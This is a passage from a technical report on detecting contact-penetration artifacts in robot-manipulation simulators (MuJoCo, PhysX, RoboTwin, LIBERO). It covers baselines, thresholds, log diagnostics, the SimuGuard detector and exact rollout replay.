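δ ≈ (1 − d) T² ζ² (d_w / d)² F / m

At depths beyond 1 mm, the default impedance stays at 0.95, and the formula simplifies to δ ≈ (2 × 10⁻⁵ s²) · F/m. The table uses this formula for a finger with an effective mass of 0.4 kg.

| Object | Effective mass of the pair | Depth at 10 N per point | Depth at 40 N per point |
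|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 9.8 g | 20 mm | 82 mm |
| 100 g | 80 g | 2.5 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 kg | 286 g | 0.8 mm | 2.8 mm |

A finger that presses on a 100 g cube with 40 N at a single point sinks 10 mm into it. If the same force acts through four contact points, the depth is 2.5 mm. In both cases the policy has only closed the gripper firmly. For a 10 g object at 40 N, the calculated depth is larger than the width of a drinks can, so the two fingers would meet inside the object long before the forces balanced.

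With the default settings, the formula gives a stiffness (force divided by depth) of 4,000 N/m for the 100 g cube, close to that of the silicone fingerpad Achilli and colleagues measured. A depth of 2.5 mm at 10 N is therefore believable for a robot with soft fingertips, but not for a steel gripper on a steel part. MuJoCo uses the same contact settings for both unless someone changes them.

Stacking can increase overlap, as squeezing does. Suppose a 1 kg block rests on a 10 g box, with four contact points on each level. The box carries about a hundred times its own weight, so it sinks about 5 mm into the table, and the block sinks about 5 mm into the box. Resting depth is independent of mass only for a body that carries nothing else.

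Contact settings also differ between pairs. When two shapes have different settings, MuJoCo normally uses a weighted average of the two, unless one shape has a higher priority. Softening the gripper's pads therefore changes the depth of every contact the pads make, but does not change the contact between the object and the table.

### Landings and flickering contacts

An object that lands on a soft contact at speed u first sinks past its resting depth. With MuJoCo's default damping, the greatest depth is about uT/e, where T is the contact's time constant (0.02 s by default) and e ≈ 2.718. An object dropped from 5 cm lands at about 1 m/s, so it sinks in by about 7 mm before rising to its resting depth. In an engine with rigid contact and a 4 ms step, the same object can sink in by up to 4 mm, the distance it travels in one step.

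The force of this landing also peaks at about ten times the object's weight in MuJoCo, and at about 25 times in an engine that stops the object within one 4 ms step. Force spikes like these occur in a sound rollout whenever the gripper lets go a little too high.

Contact points also appear and disappear while a body barely moves. If a block rocks slightly and stands on two diagonal corners for a moment, each corner carries half the weight instead of a quarter. The depth at each goes from 0.11 to 0.21 mm, but the total force on the block hardly changes. A baseline for single contact points will therefore look much noisier than one for pairs of bodies.

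### Unfinished iterations and large mass ratios

Genesis uses soft contacts because they keep the simulation stable at time steps too long for a solver with hard constraints. The overlap that soft contacts allow remains even if the solver finds the exact solution, and stopping the solver early adds a separate error.

The size of that error depends on the algorithm. MuJoCo's guide recommends the Newton method for most models because it usually converges in around five iterations and rarely needs more than 20. Projected Gauss-Seidel progresses quickly at first but then slows, especially with large mass ratios. It also updates contacts one after another, so a symmetrical gripper can show different forces on its left and right fingers. An evaluator who sees such a difference should check the solver before attributing it to the policy.

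Tight-fitting parts need more solver computation than most benchmark scenes. In *Factory*, Narang, Storey and colleagues simulated nuts and bolts in PhysX. They estimated that a Jacobi solver running at 60 frames per second needs eight substeps per frame and 64 iterations to keep such a scene stable. They also described an earlier comparison of simulators on a frictionless nut and bolt, in which Bullet and MuJoCo became unstable, while Chrono and Houdini let the parts penetrate. Those engine versions are several years old, but a high noise level is still likely with threaded parts.

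The best controlled test of difficult contacts uses scenes from the unit tests of Rigid IPC, the simulator that rules out overlap. These scenes include cubes meeting edge to edge and a spike falling into a wedge. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 of them for five seconds each in Rigid IPC, MuJoCo and PhysX. The scenes contain no robot, so nothing should move much faster than free fall allows. Zhou and colleagues counted an engine error when a body exceeded 1.5 times the speed of free fall from the highest starting point.

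| Simulator | Physics step | Scenes with an error | Highest ratio to free-fall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid IPC | 10 ms | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |
| MuJoCo | 2 ms | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 1 of 13 | 4.73 |

The one error was the launch described earlier, in which PhysX threw a light cube out from under a heavy one. PhysX handled the spikes, wedges and corners as well as the other two did. In an audit, a heavy body pressing on a light one is therefore more suspicious than a sharp edge. However, the test measures only speed. By the squeeze formula, the light cube would also sink in deeply in MuJoCo, but it would pass the test if it came out slowly.

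Sound simulations of the same scene can also differ a lot. In the test where two corners meet, the peak speed was 3.4 m/s in Rigid IPC, 14.7 m/s in PhysX and 21.0 m/s in MuJoCo, all no faster than free fall could produce. Presumably the falling body slid off its support earlier in some simulators than in others. So a baseline from one engine is of little use for another.

### Collision shapes that differ from the visible mesh

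Some overlap appears only because the measurement used a different surface from the one the solver used. Suppose a round peg 16 mm across has a collision shape with 16 flat sides, whose corners lie on the peg's true surface. The middle of each side then lies 0.15 mm inside the peg. When the solver rests one of these sides exactly against a wall, the drawn peg penetrates the wall by 0.15 mm. With eight sides, the overlap is 0.6 mm, as large as the clearance of the holes in IndustReal.

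Splitting a hollow object into convex pieces causes another kind of noise. Narang and colleagues warn that contacts between such pieces can have undesirable normals and that parts may snag on them. RoboTwin's can and basket appear to make a single contact, but there are 1,188 possible pairs of pieces between them.

The visible surface can also give the controller a wrong target. *DeVI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated human to handle objects by imitating generated videos. To make the videos realistic, the team replaces the plain body model with a textured human mesh of matching size, pose and position, then recovers the hand motion from the video. Any remaining misalignment between the recovered hand and the object can place a fingertip's target inside the object. The joint motors would then press the finger against the surface for as long as the target stays there, and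 the log would show steady overlap and force. The team found that precise alignment between the recovered motion and the scene was crucial for physical interaction, and added a step that adjusts the hand until it meets the object in at least one frame.

### Overlap before the policy acts

The 650 LIBERO starting states with objects inside the floor or table are all the stored states of the ten tasks in one suite, LIBERO-Object, and of three tasks in another, LIBERO-10. Within a scene, the states differ only in the objects' horizontal positions, so the penetration depth is the same in each state.

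The score barely changes, with the policy π0.5 succeeding in 96.2% of the 130 rollouts that began from these states and in 94.8% of the other 270. But that comparison mixes easy and hard tasks. All 100 rollouts of LIBERO-Object are in the affected group, and 97 of them succeeded. The other 30 affected rollouts are from LIBERO-10, where 28 of them succeeded, compared with 59 of the 70 unaffected ones. The affected starts clearly don't ruin the tasks, but they could have a small effect that isn't visible in these numbers. Moving the objects up to the surface and rerunning the same tasks would be a better test.

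These states show why a baseline needs a separate category for the settling period. If an evaluator pooled all steps, the maximum depth in every LIBERO-Object rollout would come from before the robot moved, and a deep overlap later would look normal.

### Building a baseline

The first run needs no policy. Once the scene has settled, a few seconds of recording with the robot holding still gives the resting depth and force of every touching pair. These values should roughly match the formula. A pair that rests ten times deeper than predicted probably carries a load, has unusual settings or starts inside its support.

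The next runs to add to the baseline use a scripted expert, a hand-written controller that knows the true object poses. They add grasps, lifts and placements at forces the benchmark's designers considered reasonable. But expert runs can contain the same faults as policy runs. In RoboTwin's released engine, 18 of 60 expert runs of the can task and 6 of 60 runs of a task that stacks three bowls contained a contact artifact. Without a check, the baseline would include these artifacts.

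The third set consists of sound rollouts by the policy itself, because policies often squeeze harder, release higher and regrasp more often than an expert. An evaluator needs to choose these rollouts by a criterion other than depth, because discarding the deepest ones and calculating the normal depth from the rest would set the threshold too low. Human review or a motion-based detector avoids this problem, though neither is perfect. A member of Zhou and colleagues' team watched 200 rollouts from RoboLab and RoboDojo that the team's detector had passed and found an artifact in one of them.

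For each pair of bodies, the evaluator then divides the rollouts into phases: settling, approach, grasp, carry, placement, release and rest. Contact onsets and the gripper command usually mark the boundaries. For each pair and phase, the evaluator computes the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the distribution of the largest value in each rollout. Percentiles are preferable to a mean and standard deviation because a few landings can dominate the latter two. For the 100 g cube above, a sound baseline in MuJoCo might show penetration of 0.1 mm against the table at rest, 2.5 mm against each finger during the carry and 7 mm against the table on landing. The 2 mm tolerance common in work on hand grasps would flag the whole carry.

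The baseline also needs several rollouts per starting state. On the can task, LingBot-VA succeeded in some runs and failed in others from 15 of its 37 starting states, so a single run is weak evidence of the forces that a state usually produces.

### Halving the step and raising the iterations

If an overlap comes from the numerical approximation, a finer simulation should reduce it. The evaluator halves the physics step, doubles the number of steps per policy action so that each action lasts as long as before, and reruns the baseline. In a separate run, the evaluator keeps the original physics step and gives the solver several times as many iterations. The table lists the expected results.

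| Source of overlap | Step halved | More iterations |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, resting or squeezed | unchanged | unchanged |
| The same, with the time constant at its minimum of two steps | about a quarter | unchanged |
| Landing on a rigid contact | about half | little change |
| Unfinished iterations | usually smaller | smaller |
| Collision shape differs from visible mesh | unchanged | unchanged |
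| False contact | unpredictable | unpredictable |

The case in the second row is easy to mistake for numerical convergence. Halving the step in such a scene also halves the time constant, which makes the contacts stiffer. Penetration depth grows with the square of the time constant, so it falls to a quarter.

An overlap that remains at a finer timestep is not necessarily an artifact. MuJoCo models contacts as soft, and a finer timestep only computes the same soft contact more accurately. A mismatch between shapes also remains, for a similar reason.

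If a false contact disappears after a change to the simulation, that proves just as little, because any change also alters the motion. The grasp and the object's pose come out slightly different, so a false contact that depended on the exact pose may not occur. Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's recorded actions on the can task with one setting changed from the first step. Two of the recorded failures contained no artifact, yet raising the iterations turned one of them into a success, and making the can ten times heavier turned both into successes. An evaluator who saw only these results could easily conclude that an artifact had caused the failures.

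Refinement can even make an artifact worse, as when more solver iterations made PhysX throw the can out of its basket faster.

PhysX can't restore its contact caches, so saving the state just before a contact and continuing from there with a finer step doesn't avoid this problem. When Zhou and colleagues restored a saved state in Isaac Sim and changed nothing else, the bodies were between 0.2 and 1 mm from their recorded positions after 500 steps. Refinement works best on scenes that hardly move, such as a block at rest or a gripper holding an object still. For moving scenes, the evaluator should compare distributions over many rollouts rather than individual pairs of runs.

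### Choosing a threshold and counting false alarms

A threshold that sounds strict for one step can be useless over a whole evaluation. Consider an invented one with 500 rollouts of 20 s each and a 2 ms step, which makes 10,000 steps per rollout. The evaluator tracks ten combinations of body pair and phase and, to keep the sum simple, treats each as present at every step. For each, the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the baseline, so a sound step exceeds it with probability 0.001. If every rollout is sound, the expected number of alarms is

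0.001 × 10,000 × 500 × 10 = 50,000

Depths at neighbouring steps are correlated. If the depth typically stays above the threshold for 20 steps at a time, the steps above it form about 2,500 separate events, or an average of five per rollout. If the events occur at random, the chance that a sound rollout has at least one, and is therefore flagged, is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%.

Setting the threshold on the largest value in each rollout is better. Suppose the baseline has 200 sound rollouts, and the threshold for each combination is the largest depth among them. If a new sound rollout comes from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 201 chance of being the deepest of the 201 and so exceeding the threshold. With ten combinations, at most about 5% of sound rollouts exceed at least one threshold, or about 25 out of 500. Reducing this to 1% would take 999 baseline rollouts.

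Combining the ten measurements into one score requires fewer baseline rollouts. The evaluator uses 50 of them to find the typical maximum depth for each combination, then divides every depth in the remaining 150 by the typical maximum for its combination. A rollout's score is its largest ratio, and the threshold is the largest score among the 150. A new sound rollout has a 1 in 151 chance of exceeding the threshold, or about three false alarms in 500 rollouts. But doubling a 0.1 mm resting depth raises the score as much as doubling a 7 mm landing depth, so very shallow combinations need a minimum typical value.

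These rates hold only if the baseline and the new rollouts are alike. A policy that grips twice as hard will exceed the thresholds constantly, because even its sound grasps penetrate more deeply. Each policy needs its own baseline for the grasp and carry phases, but policies can share the resting values. The rates are also averages over possible baselines, so with 200 rollouts the true rate for one combination could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

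The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how common artifacts are. The estimates here use the 5% false alarm rate and assume, generously, that the thresholds catch every artifact. On RoboTwin's five container tasks, 59 of LingBot-VA's 260 rollouts contained an artifact, so 500 rollouts at that rate would give about 113 real alarms and 19 false ones. In LIBERO, 2 of 400 rollouts contained an artifact, so 500 rollouts would give two or three real alarms and 25 false ones.

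Depth still helps decide which alarms to review first. In RoboDojo, a reviewer checked 100 rollouts that Zhou and colleagues' motion-based detector had flagged. The motion was a real artifact in 24 of the 38 rollouts where the contact was at least 3 mm deep, but in only 8 of the 62 where it was shallower. Ignoring the shallower contacts would have left only 38 rollouts to review but missed a quarter of the artifacts in the sample.

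The choice of threshold may affect the auditing workload more than the final score. On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues scaled their detector's motion thresholds from half to twice their original values. The detector flagged between 9.6% and 26.7% of π0.5's rollouts, while the success rate without the flagged rollouts stayed between 29.0% and 30.6%.

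## Which patterns in the logs show that force came from overlap?

A contact deeper than its baseline may be carrying more load than usual. When a gripper squeezes a light cube, the motors supply the force and the overlap results from it. In a contact artifact, the overlap comes first and the engine turns it into force. Several patterns in the log help distinguish the two cases. Ordinary causes can produce something similar to each pattern, so an evaluator should find at least two of them before attributing the force to a contact artifact.

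### Depth that grows faster than the bodies moved

Two bodies can't sink into each other faster than they move. From one physics step to the next, the penetration depth can grow by at most

|Δx| + R |Δθ|

Here Δx is how far the object's centre moved relative to the other body, Δθ is the angle it turned, in radians, and R is the distance from its centre to its farthest point. If the reported depth grew by clearly more than this, motion didn't produce the overlap, and the engine has probably reported a false contact.

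The can that left its basket at 22 m/s fails this test. At the start of the step, the two convex pieces were 21 mm apart, too far apart for PhysX to have listed them as a contact one step earlier. The can moved less than 1 mm, yet PhysX reported 27.5 mm of overlap.

Zhou and colleagues compared penetration depth with motion in 832 contact events on RoboLab. The depth was less than 3 mm in 609 events, consistent with the motion in 163, and more than 2 mm greater than the motion in the other 60. In one of those 60, a robot finger and a bottle of dressing reached 30 mm of overlap in a single step while the bottle moved 0.1 mm, and the bottle then moved away at 2.64 m/s.

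The test distinguishes real overlaps from false contacts, but it doesn't show whether a contact is harmful. A contact that passes can still throw an object, because the engine pushes overlapping objects apart. In another RoboLab event, a spoon moved 17 mm into a plate, PhysX reported 5.2 mm of overlap, and the engine pushed the two apart.

Rotation is the most common harmless cause of this pattern if the evaluator leaves out the second term. When an object 40 cm long topples at 10 rad/s, its end moves 8 mm in a 4 ms step while its centre hardly moves. Benchmark code can also move a body directly between steps, as the code for one RoboCasa fixture does with its door. The body's logged velocity then doesn't show the movement, so the evaluator should calculate Δx and Δθ from recorded poses. If the log pairs contacts with poses from the wrong step, the same pattern appears throughout.

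### A jump in speed close to depth divided by step

An engine that removes an overlap of depth d in one time step of length h separates the bodies at about d/h. The evaluator can check whether the object's measured speed is close to this value.

| Event | Depth | d/h | Measured speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin can, median of 99 events | 21.5 mm | 5.4 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 0.8 |
| RoboTwin can, most violent event | 27.5 mm | 6.9 m/s | 22 m/s | 3.2 |
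| RoboDojo test tube, XR-1 policy | 10.9 mm | 2.7 m/s | 4.3 m/s | 1.6 |
| RoboDojo test tube, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 policy | 13 mm | 3.3 m/s | 2.6 m/s | 0.8 |
| Light cube under a heavy one, PhysX | 32 mm | 16 m/s | 63 m/s | 4.0 |
| LIBERO mug in the microwave, MuJoCo | 242.8 mm | 121 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.01 |

The ratio ranges from 0.8 to 4 in the PhysX events, so "near one" has to be read loosely. It is of little use in MuJoCo, because soft contact spreads the push over several steps.

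An ordinary landing can produce almost the same pattern. A cup that falls onto a table at 1 m/s can sink in by up to 4 mm during a 4 ms step. At that depth, d/h is 1 m/s, and the engine also changes the cup's velocity by 1 m/s to stop it, so the ratio is one even though nothing is wrong.

An ejection adds kinetic energy, so a slow object becomes fast. A landing slows the object, and even a perfect bounce only returns it at the speed it arrived with. The evaluator should therefore apply the ratio only to steps in which the object's speed rises.

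An ordinary collision can also make an object move fast. If a heavy body moving at speed u hits a light object at rest, the object leaves at up to (1 + e)u, where e is the ratio of separation speed to approach speed and is at most 1. If the object leaves more than twice as fast as everything that touched it, some of its energy came from another source.

### A contact normal that points the wrong way

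Take two convex pieces that lie side by side, one belonging to the object and one to the container wall. Let c_o and c_w be their centres, and let n be the contact normal, with its sign chosen to point from the wall to the object. A correct contact then satisfies

(c_o − c_w) · n > 0

In RoboTwin, this value was negative in almost every deep contact that began an ejection. PhysX searches iteratively for the closest points on two pieces. In the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced, the search ended too early and returned a point inside one piece or on its far side. PhysX then built the contact from the face at that point, whose normal points away from the other piece. Because it measured depth to the plane of that face, it reported a gap as an overlap as deep as the gap plus the thickness of the piece. The evaluator can therefore also check whether the reported depth matches that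 sum, since a real overlap would match it only by coincidence.

The same pattern appeared on RoboDojo, where PhysX runs different contact code on the GPU. A test tube tipped over the edge of its rack, and PhysX paired the tube with the far side of a rack wall 2 to 5 mm thick. The contact points lay 7.6 mm outside the tube.

The sign test misses some false contacts. Zhou and colleagues traced 16 false contacts between stacked bowls. Five of them had the correct face for the normal but the wrong face on the other piece, so their normals would probably pass the test.

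Checking the direction of contact normals can also raise false alarms. The evaluator has to use the centres of the convex pieces, because the centre of a hollow basket lies in empty space and a correct normal on the basket's wall may point towards or away from it. An adapter written for PhysX gives every MuJoCo normal the wrong sign. If a fingertip has sunk more than halfway through a thin wall, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the normal reverses from earlier steps even though the engine has measured the overlap correctly.

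### Motion that neither the robot nor gravity explains

SimuGuard's detector uses this fourth pattern. It needs only the contacts and each body's motion. It applies three filters in turn, with the same thresholds for every task. The last column of the table shows what happens to the can that left at 22 m/s.

| Stage | Condition | The can |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | touched another body within the last 40 ms | touching the basket |
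| Contact | faster than 0.5 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Contact | velocity changes by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step | 21.6 m/s |
| Contact | travels at least 4 cm within 240 ms | 8.8 cm per step |
| Contact | flies free for 16 ms, or stays in violent contact with its container | flew out of the basket |
| Gravity | peak speed more than 1.5 times the free-fall speed | only a fall of 11 m could excuse it |
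| Carrier | peak speed at least 1.5 times that of the fastest carrier | only a carrier above 14.7 m/s could excuse it |

A change of 0.35 m/s in 4 ms is an acceleration of about nine times gravity. The threshold scales with the engine's step length. "Violent contact" means a velocity change of at least 0.75 m/s and a speed of at least 1 m/s.

The gravity stage removes falls. It takes the height Δz that the object dropped before its peak speed, counting from at most 0.6 s before the event, and calculates the free-fall speed √(2gΔz). It then divides the object's peak speed in the 0.1 s after the event began by this free-fall speed, using a minimum of 0.05 m/s for the free-fall speed so that very small drops don't produce huge ratios.

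The carrier stage filters out events in which the robot moved the object through another body. If the robot's base pushes a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves at the basket's speed although no robot link touches it. The detector finds every body that touched both the object and the robot in the 40 ms before the event. It keeps the event only if the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as the fastest of these bodies. By the formula for knocks, this threshold filters out bounces with an e of up to 0.5.

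Both allowances can hide real artifacts. An object that has fallen 30 cm has a free-fall speed of 2.4 m/s, so the engine could throw it at 3.6 m/s and the gravity stage would still allow it. The carrier stage also covers only one body between the robot and the object. If the robot pushes a tray that pushes a box that knocks over a cup, the tray doesn't count because it doesn't touch the cup.

The gravity stage is still useful. When robots dropped bottles into a dustbin in RoboTwin, the contact stage flagged 20 events, and the gravity stage correctly removed all of them. Across six other RoboTwin tasks, the detector agreed with human reviewers on 39 of 60 rollouts without the gravity stage and on 58 with it. The carrier stage changed no result on these tasks.

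### How often the flags are right

To measure the flags' accuracy on RoboTwin's can task, Zhou and colleagues showed 60 short clips to five robotics engineers. Each engineer rated the clips alone, without knowing where they came from, and the group then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 clips centred on a flag. The other 20 clips were difficult negatives, such as the fastest motion in rollouts without a flag, and the engineers judged none of them implausible.

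The detector does far worse elsewhere. On RoboLab, only 26% of the flagged rollouts contained a real artifact, and on RoboDojo only 30%. These figures come from one reviewer, who watched 100 flagged rollouts per platform. They are weighted averages, because the sample didn't contain each kind of flag in its true proportion. The counts differ a lot between kinds:

| Platform | Kind of flag | Real artifacts |
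|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | depth at least 3 mm, and more than 2 mm beyond the motion | 15 of 18 |
| RoboDojo | other contacts at least 3 mm deep | 9 of 20 |
| RoboDojo | contacts shallower than 3 mm | 8 of 62 |
| RoboLab | a robot link involved | 12 of 21 |
| RoboLab | object against object | 11 of 36 |
| RoboLab | event in the first second | 1 of 4 |
| RoboLab | fruit that starts inside its plate | 1 of 24 |
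| RoboLab | shelf rack sliding on the table | 0 of 15 |

The RoboDojo rows are the best evidence for combining patterns. Sudden motion with excess depth was a real artifact in five out of six cases, compared with about one in eight for sudden motion at a shallow contact. Keeping only the two kinds of flag that involve deep contact would raise the share of correct flags on RoboDojo from 30% to 65%, but would miss some real artifacts.

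Part of the gap between platforms comes from differences in how often artifacts occur. On the can task, 37 of LingBot-VA's 90 rollouts had an artifact, all involving the same can and the same thin basket wall. Across RoboLab's 120 tasks, the shelf rack and the fruit produced 440 of the 1,256 flagged events. An evaluator could remove most of these by inspecting two scenes.

The detector seems to miss few artifacts with visible motion. The reviewer watched 200 unflagged rollouts and found one miss, on RoboLab. On RoboTwin, Zhou and colleagues replayed 201 unflagged LingBot-VA rollouts in a repaired engine. Four of the originals had failed, and three of those succeeded in the replay, so missed artifacts had turned a success into a failure in at most three rollouts. The repair also changes ordinary grasps, so these three may have succeeded for another reason.

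### What a detector of sudden motion misses

These reviewers judged videos, and an object that the solver squeezes too hard looks normal on video. The miss rates therefore don't cover artifacts without sudden motion.

The detector can miss a push when contacts are soft. Under MuJoCo's default settings, an overlap δ at a single contact accelerates a resting body at about δ/T², where T is the time constant of 20 ms. The overlap has to be about 35 mm deep to reach the detector's threshold of nine times gravity, though a shallower overlap is enough with several contact points or a shorter time constant. Some of the difference between the many artifacts on PhysX and the few on MuJoCo may still come from the detector rather than the engines.

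An object that passes through a wall usually moves at the speed of the hand pushing it, well below 0.5 m/s, so its path is better evidence than its speed. The evaluator can draw a line from the object's centre at one step to its centre at the next and check whether the line crosses the wall's original mesh. The positions have to be relative to the wall, or a moving basket will appear to pass through its contents. Hollow or hooked objects can produce false positives. The centre of a mug's handle is empty, and a ring can slide over a peg so that its centre crosses the peg's surface without any overlap.

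### A grip stronger than the motors

Sustained squeezing needs a test of force. In a static hold, the motor torques, gravity and contact forces on the robot cancel at every joint:

τ = g(q) − Jᵀ f

Here τ holds the joint torques, g(q) holds the torques that support the robot's weight in pose q, and f is the contact force on the robot. J converts joint velocities into the velocity of the contact point, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at that point into joint torques. For a hinge with axis a through point p_j and a contact at p, the entry of Jᵀf is a · ((p − p_j) × f). For a sliding joint with axis a, it is a · f.

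If a single contact pushes on the finger along the direction n, the largest steady force that the motors can balance is therefore at most

F_max = min over joints j of (τ_max,j + |g_j|) / |(Jᵀ n)_j|

where τ_max,j is the motor limit of joint j. For a gripper whose fingers slide straight towards each other, this is simply the force limit of the finger's drive, if the finger's weight doesn't act along its track.

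To run the test, the evaluator averages the contact forces over about 100 ms in which neither the robot nor the object moves noticeably, then sums Jᵀf over all contacts on the robot. This sum gives the torques required, which the evaluator compares with the torques the simulated drives applied and with the limits of the real motors.

Suppose a finger presses on an object 60 mm from its hinge, and the real motor can supply 1.2 N·m. Ignoring the finger's weight, it can hold at most 20 N. If the log shows a steady 50 N, the hinge needs 3 N·m. The cause then depends on what the drive applied:

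- If the drive applied 3 N·m, the simulated motor is too strong. The grip would fail on the real robot, but the force came from the motor, and any overlap is a consequence of it.
- If the drive applied only 1.2 N·m, the remaining 1.8 N·m came from somewhere else. A mechanical stop, a linkage that couples the two fingers, or friction that PhysX left out of the contact report could each supply it. If none of them does, the code may be setting the finger's position directly. The finger then acts as if its motor had no limit, and the depth of the overlap determines the force.

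A large contact force can be physically valid even if it seems to exceed what the motors can produce. A hinge's bearing carries any push along its axis, and an arm stretched out straight can press hard on a wall with little joint torque. Jᵀn is close to zero in these directions, so the formula allows for both cases. Motion is a more serious problem because a static equation omits the inertial forces on a hand that is still slowing down.

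The test can also miss a finger that has sunk into an object, because contacts may push on the finger from opposite sides and cancel in Jᵀf. The required torque is then small even though the object holds the finger tightly. Comparing the vector sum of the forces on the finger with the sum of their magnitudes reveals the cancellation. The two sums are nearly equal when a finger presses on a flat face, but when it is trapped inside a mesh, the vector sum is small and the sum of magnitudes is large. A finger wedged in a mug's handle also produces this pattern, with no more than the normal amount of overlap.

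SimuGuard doesn't include a force balance. The equation is standard mechanics, but an evaluator can't infer from that how many false alarms the test would raise on a real benchmark.

### Objects that stick to an open gripper

The reviewer found one artifact among RoboLab's unflagged rollouts, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. The remote moved with the gripper, so its speed never jumped. Zhou and colleagues then wrote a rule that flags an object if it still travels with the fingers after they have opened. Half a second after opening, nothing else may touch or support the object, and the object and gripper must then move at least 10 cm together within two seconds. An open gripper doesn't squeeze, so friction shouldn't be able to hold the object up.

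The rule flagged 109 rollouts of π0.5 and 70 of GR00T N1.7, another robot policy. The sudden-motion detector had flagged only 45 of these 179, so the two methods find mostly different rollouts. Of the 20 flagged clips that Zhou and colleagues checked, half were false alarms, and five of those ten came from tasks in which the robot packs cans or boxes into a bin. With so few clips, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. The rule was written from the remote control example, so the fact that it flags that example is not evidence of its accuracy.

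An open finger can hold up some objects without sticking, such as a mug hanging by its handle or a plate balanced on top. The direction of the contact force distinguishes these cases from sticking. If a finger carries a mug from below, the normal force points upwards and equals the mug's weight. If the normal force is horizontal or close to zero, the log contains no explanation for why the object stays up.

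### Automated searches for physics faults

All these tests find a fault only if a policy triggers it. Fuzzing instead feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks the results automatically. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied fuzzing to Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, four physics engines that also calculate gradients.

The PhyFu tool relies on the fact that, in a simple mechanical system without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. PhyFu simulates one starting state, changes it slightly, and uses the engine's gradients to adjust the changed state until both runs end in the same state. If the starting states still differ at that point, the simulation is wrong. If the adjustment never makes the final states match, PhyFu flags the gradients as wrong.

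PhyFu tested 10,000 inputs on each of eight combinations of engine and scene, and found 5,932 that triggered an error. Xiao and colleagues treat 341 of these as possible false positives because they show no recognisable error pattern. Many of the rest triggered gradient errors, which do not affect the evaluation of a finished policy.

Two of the faults they traced involve contact. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied the impulse to each colliding pair twice, so their velocities changed twice as much as they should have. If the log recorded each impulse only once, comparing each object's logged impulses with its change in momentum would reveal the error. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each step, which is a common cause of overlap. Its developers called the problem "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

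PhyFu can't replace an audit of rollouts. It relies on each final state having only one possible starting state, and friction breaks that property. For example, a block that slides to a stop could have started from many places at many speeds. Every ordinary grasp depends on friction. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test MuJoCo or PhysX. They advise against comparing engines with each other, since two sound engines can disagree just because they use different material models or integration methods.

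The results in PhyFu support checking the starting states of a benchmark. More than 70% of randomly generated arm positions were invalid, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. Brax simulated such states without a warning. PhyFu avoids them by starting from one valid state and collecting the states that the simulation reaches from there.

Physics faults can also be detected automatically from video. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 video game clips, half of them with a physics fault. The set, called PhysiXFails, is meant for testing detectors rather than finding faults. Objects sink into or through each other in 13.2% of the faulty clips. The largest category, at 22%, is objects that float without support.

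The best method for detecting whether a clip contained a fault used the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro and was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When prompted to identify the broken physical rule, which was a separate task, Gemini reached 89.5%. Newer models may well do better.

The video method found 62% of the faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 24% of the sound ones. At those rates, only about one flag in 77 would be real on LIBERO, where 0.5% of rollouts contain an artifact. Video also can't show what launched an object between two frames. It is better suited to faults such as a drill hanging from an open finger or a can passing through a wall, which stay visible for many frames and which SimuGuard's speed thresholds miss.

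## How can one tell whether a policy exploited the overlap or merely met it?

A flag in the log means that an object moved in a way that neither the robot nor gravity explains, but it doesn't show whether the policy benefited from the motion. An evaluator has to determine separately whether the contact response was false, whether it decided the outcome of the rollout, and whether the policy has come to depend on it.

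The three questions can have different answers for the same rollout. In one LIBERO rollout, a finger touched a ketchup bottle again while releasing it, and the bottle's speed rose from 0.25 to 0.62 m/s for one step. Zhou and colleagues count this as a contact artifact, but the rollout succeeded and the artifact probably didn't affect the result. The false contact that threw LingBot-VA's can out of its basket decided the outcome against the policy. For Cheney's evolved soft robots, which moved by sinking into the ground, the answer to all three questions is yes.

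The first question can be answered with the log and a geometric check. The second requires an experiment on the recorded rollout, and the third requires experiments on the policy.

### Replaying a rollout exactly

To find out whether an artifact decided a rollout's outcome, the evaluator reruns the rollout without the artifact. Everything else must stay the same, so the evaluator first needs an exact replay of the recorded rollout. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene in a fresh process from its seed, the number that fixes the random layout. It then applies the recorded robot inputs from the first physics step onward, without running the policy.

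Zhou and colleagues reproduced every recorded number in all 96 failed RoboTwin rollouts they replayed, covering 2.42 million steps. They got the same result for 25 rollouts on a second machine, 110 on RoboLab and 13 on RoboDojo. Replays have to restore relevant values that benchmarks keep outside the physics simulation. For example, RoboTwin's success check reads the gripper opening that the program last commanded. Without that value, only 7 of 12 replayed failures on the three-bowl task kept their recorded outcome. LIBERO places fixtures with a random generator that ignores the seed, so SimuGuard has to restore the recorded poses before replaying. Three replays of a RoboTwin cabinet task drifted from the recording before the artifact occurred, and the team left them out of its counts.

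PhysX can't restore its contact caches, so a replay that starts from a state saved just before the artifact may diverge from the original run. NVIDIA's *PhysX Limitations* advises users to restart from the beginning, which is much slower. In SAPIEN, trajectories restored during contact ended up millimetres to centimetres away from the recording.

With false contacts, restoring a state can also remove the artifact under study. PhysX starts its search for the closest points on two shapes from a result it stored earlier, and the false contact that gave the can its speed of 22 m/s depends on a result from five steps before. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the can's pose back unchanged just before the artifact, PhysX discarded the stored results, and the artifact disappeared in 6 of 9 rollouts. An evaluator who had changed a setting at the same moment would have attributed the disappearance to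 the setting. Restoring a state doesn't always remove the artifact, since two false contacts on RoboDojo reappeared from a saved state.

Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* warns that rounding differences in the least significant bits can also make simulations diverge over many frames. It strongly advises against changing material properties during a GPU simulation, so a rerun with different friction should set it before the first step.

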